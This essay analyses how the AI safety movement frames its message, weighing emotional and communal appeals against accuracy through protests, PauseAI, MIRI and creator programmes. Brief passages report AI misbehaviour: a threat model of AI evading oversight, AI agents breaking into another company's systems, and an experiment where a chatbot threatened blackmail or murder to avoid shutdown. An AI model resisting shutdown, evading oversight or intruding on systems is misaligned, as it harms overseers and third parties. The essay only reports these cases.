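# Emotional and communal appeal in the movement for safe AI, and what it costs in accuracy

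## The movement for safe AI and the choice it faces about its message

The AI safety movement consists of organisations and volunteers who campaign for governments or companies to slow, pause or regulate AI development because they think it could cause a catastrophe. Many of them worry most about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. They disagree about how to explain the danger to the public. A message that frightens, angers or comforts people may win more supporters than a dry one, but it may also mislead them about the danger.

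The fear centres on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied advanced AI for more than two decades. He argues that a capable enough system could form goals that conflict with human interests, evade oversight and gather the resources to run on its own. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 50 per cent, though he does not think it inevitable, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026). Others in the movement give lower odds. The demands differ too. MIRI wants an urgent international pause on developing the most advanced systems. Stop the AI Race, a protest group founded by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, wants the head of every large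 AI company to promise publicly that the company will stop developing more advanced models if all the others credibly stop too. Some groups ask only for stronger regulation.

### From insider advocacy to public campaigning

For most of its history the movement relied on insider advocacy, seeking change through officials, experts and company staff instead of the public. Early advocates worried that public attention might set off a race to build the systems they feared. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* grants that this worry was not paranoid, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* helped lead to the founding of OpenAI. Insider advocacy also got results. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency requirements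 in the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay the Act.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the reduction of extinction risk from AI to be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement included no argument, estimate of the odds or policy proposal. This allowed people who agreed on little else to sign it, but it gave alarmed readers no guidance on what to do next. Although the statement was public, it relied on the standing of its signatories for influence, much as insider advocacy does.

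PauseAI and ControlAI started in the same year. PauseAI organises volunteers and street protests to call for a pause. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that PauseAI's first demonstration in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office, had two participants, one of them Joseph Miller, now director of Pause AI UK. ControlAI, based in London, briefs legislators on the danger of extinction and encourages citizens to write to them.

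By 2025 insider advocates faced richer opponents. That August a group of investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to spend supporting American candidates who favour the industry and opposing those who do not. Campaigners without such money had more reason to seek large numbers of supporters. A handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. Trazzi fasted for a week outside DeepMind's London office because, he told Transformer, a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company. In September Soares and his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. A member of Congress held it up in the chamber the following January, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares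 and Sabien, 2026). For most of MIRI's history, its leaders had treated persuading the public as a distraction.

The campaign broadened again in 2026. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme, began helping video creators explain AI risk on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. ControlAI and PauseAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. In August, climate activists, civil rights leaders and unionists launched Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that aims to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and to win federal legislation, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

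Public attention jumped in September. OpenAI had already disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. "Suddenly the message clicks," Miller told Foot. The pollster David Shor, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, found that the importance voters attach to AI rose as much in one week as in the previous year. Soares, who used to struggle for lawmakers' attention, went to Washington to meet one representative and says about six came through the room.

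### How large the movement is now

Street protests are the easiest part of the movement to count, though the counts often disagree:

- In February 2026 more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.
- In March nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco by the count of Trazzi, who called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Transformer put the crowd at anything from a few dozen to a couple of hundred.
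- On 11 July about 400 people joined the next San Francisco march, according to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026), or just over 200, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*.
- On 17 September dozens marched there, as Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported.
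- On 20 October Irreplaceable held a walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses. KQED counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI.
- On 14 November about 150 people rallied at OpenAI's headquarters, and Stop the AI Race had announced gatherings in some 20 cities worldwide, according to Enikos' *Stop The AI Race*, a Greek report based on the news agency AFP.
- In late November Pause AI UK drew "hundreds" in London, in Yeni Şafak's account. A Russian outlet relaying the state agency TASS, Подмосковье сегодня, in *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу»*, gave about 1,000, a figure that needs better support than that.

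London's crowds may have grown over the year, but San Francisco's did not, even after the alarm in September. The September march and the October walkout fell on working days, which explains part of the drop, but the November rally was on a Saturday and still drew fewer people than July's. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has offered another explanation, which is that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

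The march on Washington is a harder test, because its organisers set a threshold in advance. On the page *March to Stop Superintelligence*, part of the campaign for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, they promise to schedule the march once 100,000 people have pledged to come, and they warn that a small march can send the wrong message. The page's designer likewise argues in *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March* that small protests may not be worth the effort. By the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about one per cent of the target. MIRI still described the march as conditional in August, and there is no sign that the organisers have since set a date. Both reports predate the September surge, so the total may now be much higher.

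The movement looks bigger by other measures. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to Pause AI UK's campaign within days in September, though he gave no source for the number. In Shor's poll, 64 per cent of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues by importance, and Mowshowitz himself doubts that the full swing in opinion will hold. Three weeks before the American midterm elections, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described political committees that favour AI safety as a major funding force, while Leading the Future had reported no new donations for the quarter. The movement thus has wide sympathy and growing funds, but few people who will turn up in person. Campaigners argue so much about the message because they hope the right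 one will turn sympathisers into participants.

Those who do turn up want different things, and a wider message that brings in more people can put off some of those already there. The novelist Robin Sloan wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he joined the July march because he admired the precision of its single demand, and that he would have stayed away from a march about the general idea that AI is bad. Around him people carried signs reading "Stop slop" and complained of rising rents and job cuts. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, written by someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, describes mixed feelings about marching in a protest that PauseAI organised jointly with a broader campaign against big technology companies. It takes deepfakes and job losses seriously but calls the worry about AI's water use dumb.

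### Appeals, comfort and the four parts of accuracy

Anyone who speaks about AI has to frame it, which means choosing which parts of an issue to stress, and in what words, so that an audience sees it in a certain way. People disagree about several kinds of framing.

An emotional appeal is a message designed to make people feel something, such as fear, anger or hope, so that they will believe or act. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, makes such an appeal in *A future worth fighting for*, where he contrasts the danger of superintelligence with mothers hugging their children and songs around a campfire. The definition depends on the speaker's purpose, because a flat statement can frighten people just as much. For example, the organisers of the Washington march write that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, and add that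 they are "not exaggerating for effect".

A communal appeal invites people to join for the sake of belonging, including friendship, shared identity, meetings and common rituals. Pull The Plug, a British group, has called a march in London for 5 December 2026. Its form, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lets people choose to walk with a climate, anti-racist, trade union or student bloc, among others, and offer to help with art, craft or music. A Berkeley student at the November rally in San Francisco was not discouraged by the movement's small reach, and told AFP, which Enikos cited, that people who keep whispering together will make a lot of noise.

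A comforting message is one shaped to relieve distress, for instance by suggesting that the danger is smaller or easier to prevent than its author believes. A hopeful message can still be honest. Miller told Foot that without a pause a 10 per cent chance of extinction is "somewhat optimistic", but that he expects people to recognise the danger and stop in time. He also said that a pause would require less of the public than climate policy does. If he believes what he says, he is giving his own forecast, which others can dispute. A campaigner who privately expected to fail and said the same thing to keep volunteers cheerful would be misleading them. Remarks like Miller's also build efficacy, the belief that an action would reduce a danger and that one can take it.

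To say how such messages lose accuracy, one has to separate four meanings of the word, because a speaker can be accurate in three of them and still fail on the fourth.

- Truth means that each statement is correct. A speaker who says that AI agents broke into three companies, with the caution that the published reports deserve, fails on truth alone if the real number was two.
- Calibration means that confidence matches the evidence. A speaker who announced in 2024 that AI agents would certainly break out of a test by the end of 2026, on evidence that supported only a guess, turned out to be right and was still badly calibrated.
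- Proportion means that what is stressed matches what matters. A group fails on proportion alone if it openly names extinction as its chief concern in the last line of a leaflet and fills the rest with correct, careful figures on data centres' water use.
- Candour means that the speaker gives the real reasons. A company lobbyist who offers senators a correct, well-hedged and balanced account of extinction risk in support of a licensing law fails on candour alone if the company wants the law to keep out smaller rivals.

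In practice, proportion and candour tend to fail together, as when a group that fears extinction talks to parents only about chatbots and homework. Proportion is also the hardest of the four to judge from outside, because someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy will find a leaflet about jobs well proportioned. An outsider can at least compare what a group stresses in public with what its members say they fear most.

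### Four positions and where they part

Irreplaceable's founders and like-minded organisers want to give voice to strong feelings and offer people a community in which to act on them. Yudkowsky and Soares want campaigners to say plainly what they believe, however alarming it sounds. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First and John Sherman of the AI Risk Network want to lead with everyday harms that people already face or expect soon, such as lost jobs and harm to children. The policy writer Anton Leicht rejects the idea of a popular movement and thinks the movement's best assets are the credibility of experts and the public's mild support for regulation.

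Leicht worries most about capture, the takeover of a movement's agenda by aims it was not founded for. He also worries about the radical flank, the most confrontational part of a movement, which can help or harm its moderates. That worry became more pressing after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. The camps overlap. Sherman's own main concern is extinction, and Irreplaceable's page for its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Stop the AI Race, which has one narrow demand, as a partner.

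Much of the disagreement is about questions of fact. Earlier campaigns provide some evidence, as do message tests, which are surveys, experiments and focus groups that measure how people respond to different wordings.

- Which feelings move people to act? A speaker at the March protest, in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, calls the "emotional reality" of the danger essential to reaching newcomers, and worries a moment later that they will simply give up.
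- What does belonging do to judgement? Company may give people the nerve to face a frightening idea. It may also make them slow to question what their friends believe.
- Does comfort distort? Sherman says that the task is to persuade people "that they can make a difference". Whether they can, and how much, is itself a claim that may be wrong.
- What does exaggeration cost? Opponents already accuse the movement of it: David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Campaigners who believe the worst reply that understating the danger would be the greater error.

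## The case for emotional and communal appeal

Campaigners who want to stir feeling and build a community start from a disappointment. Experts have explained the danger of advanced AI for years, and governments have done little about it. The fullest statement of the campaigners' case comes from da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026). Maxime Fournes is chief executive of PauseAI, an international federation that is separate from Holly Elmore's PauseAI US. He and Matilda da Rui reason back from the policy they want to the people who could win it. Simplified, the argument has three steps:

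1. Politicians will restrict AI only when doing so stops being costly for them.
2. It stops being costly when many voters visibly care and will remember the issue at an election.
3. Few people become that committed because of an argument. They commit because something moves them and because people they trust are already involved.

Da Rui and Fournes base the third step mainly on trust. Elsewhere, PauseAI gives more weight to feeling. Its *Theory of Change* describes the core problem in politics as a lack of information and of "emotional internalization".

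### From policy to pressure

To illustrate the first step, da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk and more or less believes it, but does nothing. Her constituents never write to her about AI, her government is courting the industry for investment, and her colleagues would rather wait to see who ends up looking foolish. They say they met a real case in February 2026, when MEP Saskia Bricmont told them at a Brussels conference that she agreed with them but needed more public support.

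In the second step, numbers matter more than eloquence. Da Rui and Fournes borrow from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that movements impress politicians by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Many clumsy letters can therefore still help, because expert briefers make the argument and the letters only have to show that voters care. A crowd also makes it safer for people who agree in private to say so publicly. Fournes compares them to someone choosing a restaurant for a date, who will get less of the blame for a bad meal if the place is packed than if it is empty.

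PauseAI presents these two steps with more confidence than the evidence supports. A politician who tells activists that she needs more public support may be describing her situation or politely ending the conversation. Da Rui and Fournes concede that governments agreed on earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them, but they reply that companies and states want advanced AI far more than anyone wanted cloned humans. They also say that a pause would need more than their movement, including agreement among experts and officials and a technical plan for enforcing it.

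Joseph Miller of Pause AI UK has used the American sugar industry as a model. After a politician made a rude joke to a sugar lobbyist, people in his district who feared for their jobs called him for five weeks. The story is good evidence that organised voters can frighten a politician. But the callers were protecting their livelihoods, and nobody had to move them with stories or offer them friendship. Da Rui and Fournes partly accept this point, and expect AI safety to grow faster once people see it as a matter of their own interests rather than a cause taken up for future generations.

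### How people come to join

The third step has the most research behind it. The best-known study concerns Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign that brought volunteers, most of them white students from the North, to Mississippi to register Black voters. Klansmen murdered three civil rights workers as the campaign began. The sociologist Doug McAdam later found the original application forms and published his analysis in 1986. Of 1,068 applicants, 720 went to Mississippi and 239 withdrew beforehand. The forms asked applicants why they wanted to go, which groups they belonged to and whom the organisers should keep informed about their summer. McAdam could compare those who went with those who withdrew, using the motives and friendships they had reported before anyone knew who would drop out.

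The two groups had given similar reasons for applying. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other volunteers. Da Rui and Fournes cite the study to show that ties matter more than strength of conviction. That is right within this sample, but everyone in it had believed in the cause enough to apply, so the comparison cannot show that belief is unimportant. McAdam himself treated sympathy with a movement's goals as a requirement for joining. He also distinguished high-risk activism from activism that is safe and takes little effort. Signing a petition or marching through San Francisco on a Saturday is much closer to the second kind.

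Social ties can also hold people back. In 1993 McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen returned to the Freedom Summer data and found that a tie helped most when it reinforced an identity that mattered to the applicant. Da Rui and Fournes conclude from this that a local group has to be a place where caring about AI risk is ordinary, because a worried parent or a cautious engineer may have colleagues who find the subject embarrassing.

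Some people join a movement without knowing anyone in it. The sociologist James Jasper used the term "moral shock" for an event or piece of information that outrages people so much that they lean towards political action. In a 1995 study, he and Jane Poulsen found that friends and earlier political groups had brought in many of the anti-nuclear protesters, while the animal rights protesters more often traced their involvement to something they had read or seen. John Sherman came to AI safety through something he read. According to Transformer, he was a television producer in Baltimore who knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's warning of extinction in a 2023 magazine article.

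Surveys of protesters miss everyone who saw the same picture or read the same article and stayed at home. Jasper thought most people resign themselves to unpleasant news. His work shows that shock can recruit strangers, but not how often it does. Experiments on fear, anger and hope are a better guide to how often shock recruits people.

Neither shock nor friendship explains why a cause makes sense to the person who joins it. David Snow and three colleagues took up that question in 1986 with the idea of frame alignment, the process by which a movement's account of the world comes to fit with what a person already values and believes. They described four ways of achieving it, all of which AI campaigners use:

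- **Bridging** reaches people who already agree but belong to no group. ControlAI does this when it helps worried citizens write to their legislators.
- **Amplification** strengthens a value that people already hold, as when De Simone writes about mothers hugging their children.
- **Extension** takes up issues outside the movement's original aims because they matter to the people it wants to reach. PauseAI's 2026 campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" uses worry about employment as a way into a conversation about catastrophe.
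- **Transformation** replaces one understanding with another. Someone who thinks of chatbots as handy tools comes to see them as early versions of something that could kill everyone.

Bridging need not make a message less accurate, but extension risks making it less proportionate and less candid. Snow and his colleagues based their scheme on fieldwork among religious groups, peace campaigners and neighbourhood activists. They assumed that nobody joins without some alignment, and did not test this on people who had not joined.

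Ziad Munson's research goes further, suggesting that people often join a movement before they firmly hold its beliefs, which is uncomfortable for anyone who cares about accuracy. For *The Making of Pro-Life Activists* (2008), he interviewed 82 people in four American cities, both anti-abortion activists and non-activists, about their lives and how their views had developed. Nearly half of the activists had not firmly opposed abortion when they first took part, and some had considered themselves pro-choice. Typically, they had just moved house, started college or gone through some other change, and someone they knew invited them to an event. They developed firm beliefs later, through taking part. People's memories of their past views are unreliable, and Munson could not interview everyone who went to one meeting and never returned. Still, converts usually have little reason to exaggerate how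 weak their old convictions were.

Hahrie Han studied what happens after people join an organisation. For *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), she used observation, interviews and surveys to compare pairs of local chapters within two national associations, one of environmentalists and one of doctors. In each pair, one chapter had many active members and the other had few. The strong chapters asked large numbers of people for small actions, such as signing a petition, but they also gave members real responsibility, had them work together and coached them to lead others. Da Rui and Fournes call their version of this recursive organising, in which a chapter leader's job is to teach other people to do the work, then help the best of them become leaders.

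These studies give good support to half of the third step, that personal ties and shared work help turn sympathisers into active members, especially when taking part demands a lot of them. The other half, that emotional messages work better than plain ones, has weaker support because none of these researchers compared two wordings of the same message. The studies also don't settle the second step, because a group can gain many devoted members without changing any law. Nothing in them suggests that the methods work better for true beliefs than for false ones. In 1980 Snow and two other colleagues found that personal ties were the main route into most of the movements they examined, both religious and political. The chief exception was Hare Krishna, which expected members to give up outside attachments and so had to recruit strangers in public places.

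### Ordinary people, creators and hunger strikers

Sherman wants the movement to build "an army of surrogates", ordinary people who talk about AI in their own communities, "not strangers from a foreign land speaking a different language". Da Rui and Fournes support a similar plan with the work of the sociologist Damon Centola, who argues that demanding or controversial behaviour spreads only when people hear about it from several contacts they trust. In an experiment published in 2010, Centola assigned about 1,500 people to online networks and tracked who signed up to a health forum after others did. In networks where people's contacts overlapped, so that the same person tended to receive several prompts, 54 per cent signed up, compared with 38 per cent in networks without that overlap. Registering on a website is a much smaller step than telling colleagues that AI may kill them, but the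 result does support spreading the message through neighbours rather than broadcasts.

Most of the money in this part of the movement has nevertheless gone into a kind of broadcasting. Campaigners pay or train people who already have an audience, hoping that followers will trust them as they would a friend. All the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total, while a single video it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, the science channel of the YouTube star Hank Green. Green told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill people. Viewers who take the sponsored episode as a sign of what he fears would be misled, even if its script is careful.

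Akshyae Singh, who co-founded the Frame Fellowship, thinks the threat is easy to grasp and that experts make it unintelligible. "My dad, my mom — I can explain it to a lot of people," he told Transformer. The fellowship's first group met in San Francisco from January to March 2026. *the quest to find the next big communicators in ai safety*, the founder's own account, reports that 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, made over 260 videos and other pieces, which drew an estimated seven million views. It also reports that fellows started protests and that at least one fellow gathered over 100 sign-ups for a new community in its first week. These numbers are much smaller than seven million, but they are more relevant to the argument, because a politician can't infer from a view that a voter cares.

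A video's success can also depend on a single word in its title. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, told an audience of Frame fellows that his video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down, flopped at first. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached ten million views. Spartz can defend the new title as true because it had a basis in the research, but it is harder to defend as proportionate, because he gave that detail the most visible place in the video for its effect on viewers.

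Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* (2026) describes a programme that relied far more on belonging. In July 2026 nearly 60 creators moved into Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley where much of the AI safety community gathers. MIRI paid part of the cost. Each fellow had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave. The video could be about anything that was not "neglectfully misinformed" or needlessly cruel. The writer Aella and Ronny Fernandez of Lighthaven, who organised the programme, repeatedly told fellows that they need not mention AI. They hoped that some fellows would come to care about the danger on their own and later speak about it to audiences who already trusted them. More than a dozen fellows told Transformer's reporter that they were having an unusually good time, and one likened every night to a sleepover.

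One of the programme's biggest successes, Avisha NessAiver's video debunking false claims about data centres' water use, got more than six million views. It corrected an error that hurts the AI industry, and it shows that short, entertaining videos can be accurate. But the fellows' opinions converged. Fernandez said he would encourage a fellow who wanted to argue against taking extinction risk seriously, yet the reporter watched hundreds of the programme's videos and never saw one that made that argument. Fernandez had foreseen the problem. "If you don't try really hard to not make an indoctrination camp," he said, "you will on accident." The organisers may have picked people who already leaned their way, or the arguments may have persuaded the fellows. Living for a month with admired hosts who believe in the danger could also have produced the same result, much as Munson's activists formed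 their convictions among new friends.

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to make the same conditional promise that Stop the AI Race now seeks from every large AI company, but he ended his fast without getting it. In Tilly's terms, a hunger strike shows commitment better than a march does because it is painful and hard to fake. It can therefore counter the suspicion that warnings about AI are a marketing trick. But it is not evidence that the warnings are correct, since people have starved themselves for mistaken causes as well.

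The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wants to turn public feeling against AI developers. He argues that laws and treaties will come too late, and that the public should treat anyone associated with building superintelligence as reckless and evil. He rules out violence and aims instead to take away the status that makes the work attractive. He thinks developers' friends and relatives could do this quickly, without waiting for any government. In the discussion under *pauseai has officially disendorsed pauseai us*, a commenter also welcomed Elmore's moral condemnation of individuals because her example lets others go further sooner.

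Miller also tailors his warnings to his listeners. He talks to conservatives about the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage, and to liberals about inequality. Choosing which real danger to mention first doesn't make a warning false, but in two cases his stronger wording blamed people who didn't deserve it. In a speech to conservatives, he claimed that the big AI companies want people's most intimate relationships to be with their AIs. A sympathetic critic replied that this might fit one or two companies that promote AI companions, but that most of the leading ones train their chatbots to refuse sexual role-play. Another critic objected to the phrase "anyone associated", which would condemn people who develop self-driving cars or work on stopping AI. Miller largely accepted this second objection.

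### PauseAI's instructions to its speakers

PauseAI has tried to write rules that encourage members to express emotion while staying accurate. A 2025 version of its *Theory of Change* told members to show their worry and anger, because "seeing emotions gives others the permission to feel emotions", and in the next item told them to emphasise uncertainty. PauseAI's *growth strategy* asks them to share personal stories, saying that people connect with people rather than abstract ideas. Members can follow this advice without overstating the danger. For example, a speaker who is frightened by a 10 per cent chance of extinction can say so and give the number.

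PauseAI wrote its newer spokesperson's guide for every representative who may have to talk to a journalist or a neighbour. The guide advises them to begin with what people already see, such as AI writing emails or replacing customer service workers, and then add that far more powerful systems are on the way. They should not "lead with science fiction". For each point the guide supplies plain wording and often a "credibility anchor", usually a statement by AI companies or a survey of researchers. Quoting the companies helps because they can hardly call their own words alarmist. But they also have products to sell and investors to impress, so their forecasts are weaker evidence than the guide implies.

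PauseAI's claims about expert opinion grow stronger as they become simpler. Its *Core Positions*, which every chapter must adopt, attributes the view that superintelligence may arrive within a decade to "many leading experts". The speaker's guide says that most AI experts believe it could, and that surveys "consistently show" a majority of researchers expecting "transformative AI" in that time, which they do not. In the largest survey, run by the research group AI Impacts in late 2023, 2,778 AI researchers gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. "Transformative AI" is a looser term, and many forecasts have since moved earlier. Even so, a volunteer who follows the guide will, without meaning to deceive, sound more certain about expert opinion than the evidence allows.

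### Shock first, caveats later

One supporter of the movement, writing in 2026, wanted that drift to be deliberate. In one week he had received nine emails about AI safety, which averaged 2,699 words, and one of them strongly recommended a six-hour podcast. He admired the emails and wanted none of them changed. But he thought the movement also needed to reach the great majority of people, who will give the subject a few minutes at most, with one line or one fact that shocks, without caveats "or even justification".

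His example is the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that the book could have changed public debate when it came out, but people in AI safety wasted the moment by adding that matters were not so simple and that many scenarios turn out well. Most of the public concluded that the subject was complicated and probably less worrying than it had sounded. He proposes that everyone in the movement join in the alarm and start hedging only once the public has a "visceral feeling" of danger and shutting down AI companies has become a respectable idea. He accepts that engaging content exaggerates and oversimplifies. Although he calls Donald Trump a liar, he presents Trump's claim that Canada has been "ripping us off for decades" as a model of technique.

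People cannot weigh a warning's caveats if they never hear the warning, and a reader who gives up on page two of a careful report may learn less than one who remembers a slogan. In the 1980s, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described a similar tension between being effective and being honest. Jasper's work on moral shock gives some reason to think that a single vivid message can bring in people with no ties to the movement.

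The two-stage plan is weakest in its second stage, for which the writer offers no evidence. The first stage will recruit people who found the unqualified message convincing. They will spend their first months as activists repeating it, which will harden their belief in it if Munson is right that beliefs harden through taking part. Their leaders will then have to tell them that it was too strong. The plan also fails on candour where the book does not, because Yudkowsky and Soares believe their title, while the plan would have people who think extinction unlikely join others in saying that it is likely.

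### Replies to the charge of inaccuracy

A modest defense of emotional campaigning is that slogans follow different rules from papers, and listeners know it. *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* discusses how little room advocacy has for qualification compared with science, since people rarely qualify everything they say in ordinary speech. Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, wondered how anyone becomes confident enough for activism. His own protest sign read "Careful Now" because he was not sure what else he could fully endorse that would fit on a sign. As his sign shows, a short message can make a weak claim instead of an overstated one, though a weak claim is probably easier to forget.

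Elmore herself replies by questioning the motives of the effective altruists who object. Their movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and it supplied much of AI safety's early money and talent. She accuses them of using "specific demands for rigor" to avoid asking whether a pause is right. She says that rigour feels virtuous, and that if they can make her look incompetent, they can forget about the question. As proof, she points out that they stayed away from her protests and then cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss protest.

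As the example suggests, some critics probably do hold activists to a standard they would never apply to a research grant, but their questions still need answers, even if the motive is bad. One respondent explained the dispute more simply, saying that reasonable people disagree about how the public would receive a pause campaign, how much safety work can be done inside AI companies and how likely disaster is. Another asked what PauseAI US had achieved and at what cost. Elmore predicted that her critics would change their minds when support for a pause became popular, not because she out-argued them. This fits her theory of how people form beliefs, but people can come to accept wrong ideas in the same way.

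Joseph Miller defended a more cautious position in a 2024 exchange, before his group had drawn any real crowds. He thought the evidence was "overwhelming" that only emotional appeals persuade large numbers of people, because advertisers do not reason with customers and no successful political campaign has run on nuanced policy arguments. Those examples show that emotion is common in persuasion, but not that nothing else works. He also argued that leaders can appeal broadly and stay honest by saying openly that they care mostly about extinction and would like to form a coalition with artists who have lost work to AI. He thought most people would be fine with that.

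That approach protects candour while giving up almost nothing, and it leaves room for strong feeling. But it covers only what leaders say about themselves, and the argument for a mass movement depends on what its members appear to say. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, responding to da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half of the people who join the group are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances about AI. The group still works to keep its core message to politicians and journalists on extinction. A politician who counted all its members as voters worried about extinction would therefore overestimate the number of such voters in the group by roughly a factor of two.

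## The case for saying plainly what one believes

Nate Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argued that people who fear AI should say so "loudly and often", even if they work in policy, because listeners respond well. Campaigners who soften a warning usually assume that the blunt version would put people off. If Soares is right, they would give up little by being candid.

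He thinks listeners pick up on how a speaker feels. They tend to treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to treat it as a serious and sensible worry if the speaker does. Softened claims also look suspicious, because someone who expects a catastrophe and asks only for annual safety reports does not seem to mean it. A campaigner who talks only about milder risks this year will have less credibility when she says next year that everyone may die.

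Soares describes a dinner in late 2024 where he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really thought. The boldest claim anyone made was that future AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and this could start in as little as three years.

By courage Soares means the content of a message, not its tone. A speaker can tell a senator politely that he need not agree, offer to explain the reasons and work with him on other matters. What counts is whether the speaker has named the main problem and how bad he thinks it is. Two of Soares's contrasts make the idea clearer:

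- Someone who thinks superintelligence is a pressing danger can call the race to build it "ridiculously risky" and say that humanity should stop. The evasive alternative is to remark that everyone can agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists to make bioweapons.
- Someone who thinks the danger is large can say, "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." The evasive alternative is to say that even a very small chance deserves attention because the consequences would be so huge.

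Both evasive remarks may be true, but they mislead because of who makes them. A biologist who worries mainly about bioweapons could make the first in complete honesty.

### When silence misleads

In an earlier essay, *Lying is cowardice, not strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023) made the moral case more fiercely. They wrote that hiding a belief in ways that predictably lead people to believe something false is lying, whatever the intention. They attacked colleagues in AI safety who privately thought that a saner world would stop all progress towards human-level AI, but publicly argued mostly for responsible scaling policies. These are company rules that let development continue as long as safeguards keep pace with what the systems can do. By keeping quiet about their view, these colleagues made it harder for others to speak, because people often told Leahy and Alfour that theirs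 was a minority view even within AI safety, and AI companies used this against them.

Leahy and Alfour, unlike Soares, admit that anyone who starts being honest in public will "suffer a personal hit in the short term". They say the benefits come when many influential people do it together. That is a good reason to organise a joint statement, but it gives little reassurance to a lone adviser who may lose her access to officials.

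Readers of the essay raised two sound objections. First, people can honestly campaign for their second choice. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can ask for $15, as long as she doesn't hide that she would prefer $20. Second, many of the accused may never have held the belief in question. If so, accusing them of lying treats ordinary disagreement as a moral failing.

A third commenter gave a better example of misleading by omission, from Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then asked about jobs. Altman also talked about jobs until another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared causing "significant harm to the world". If extinction was still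 his worst fear, his answer was true but lacked candor because it didn't mention extinction.

### Informing lawmakers instead of persuading them

Alfour later devised ControlAI's campaign among lawmakers. Drawing on it, *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) divides the work into four steps: getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them to care and getting them to act. Alfour thinks persuasion is the easiest step, since people already want to stay alive. He says most policy groups treat it as the hard one, and so worry about seeming respectable. In his experience, most lawmakers and ordinary citizens have never heard that superintelligence might cause extinction.

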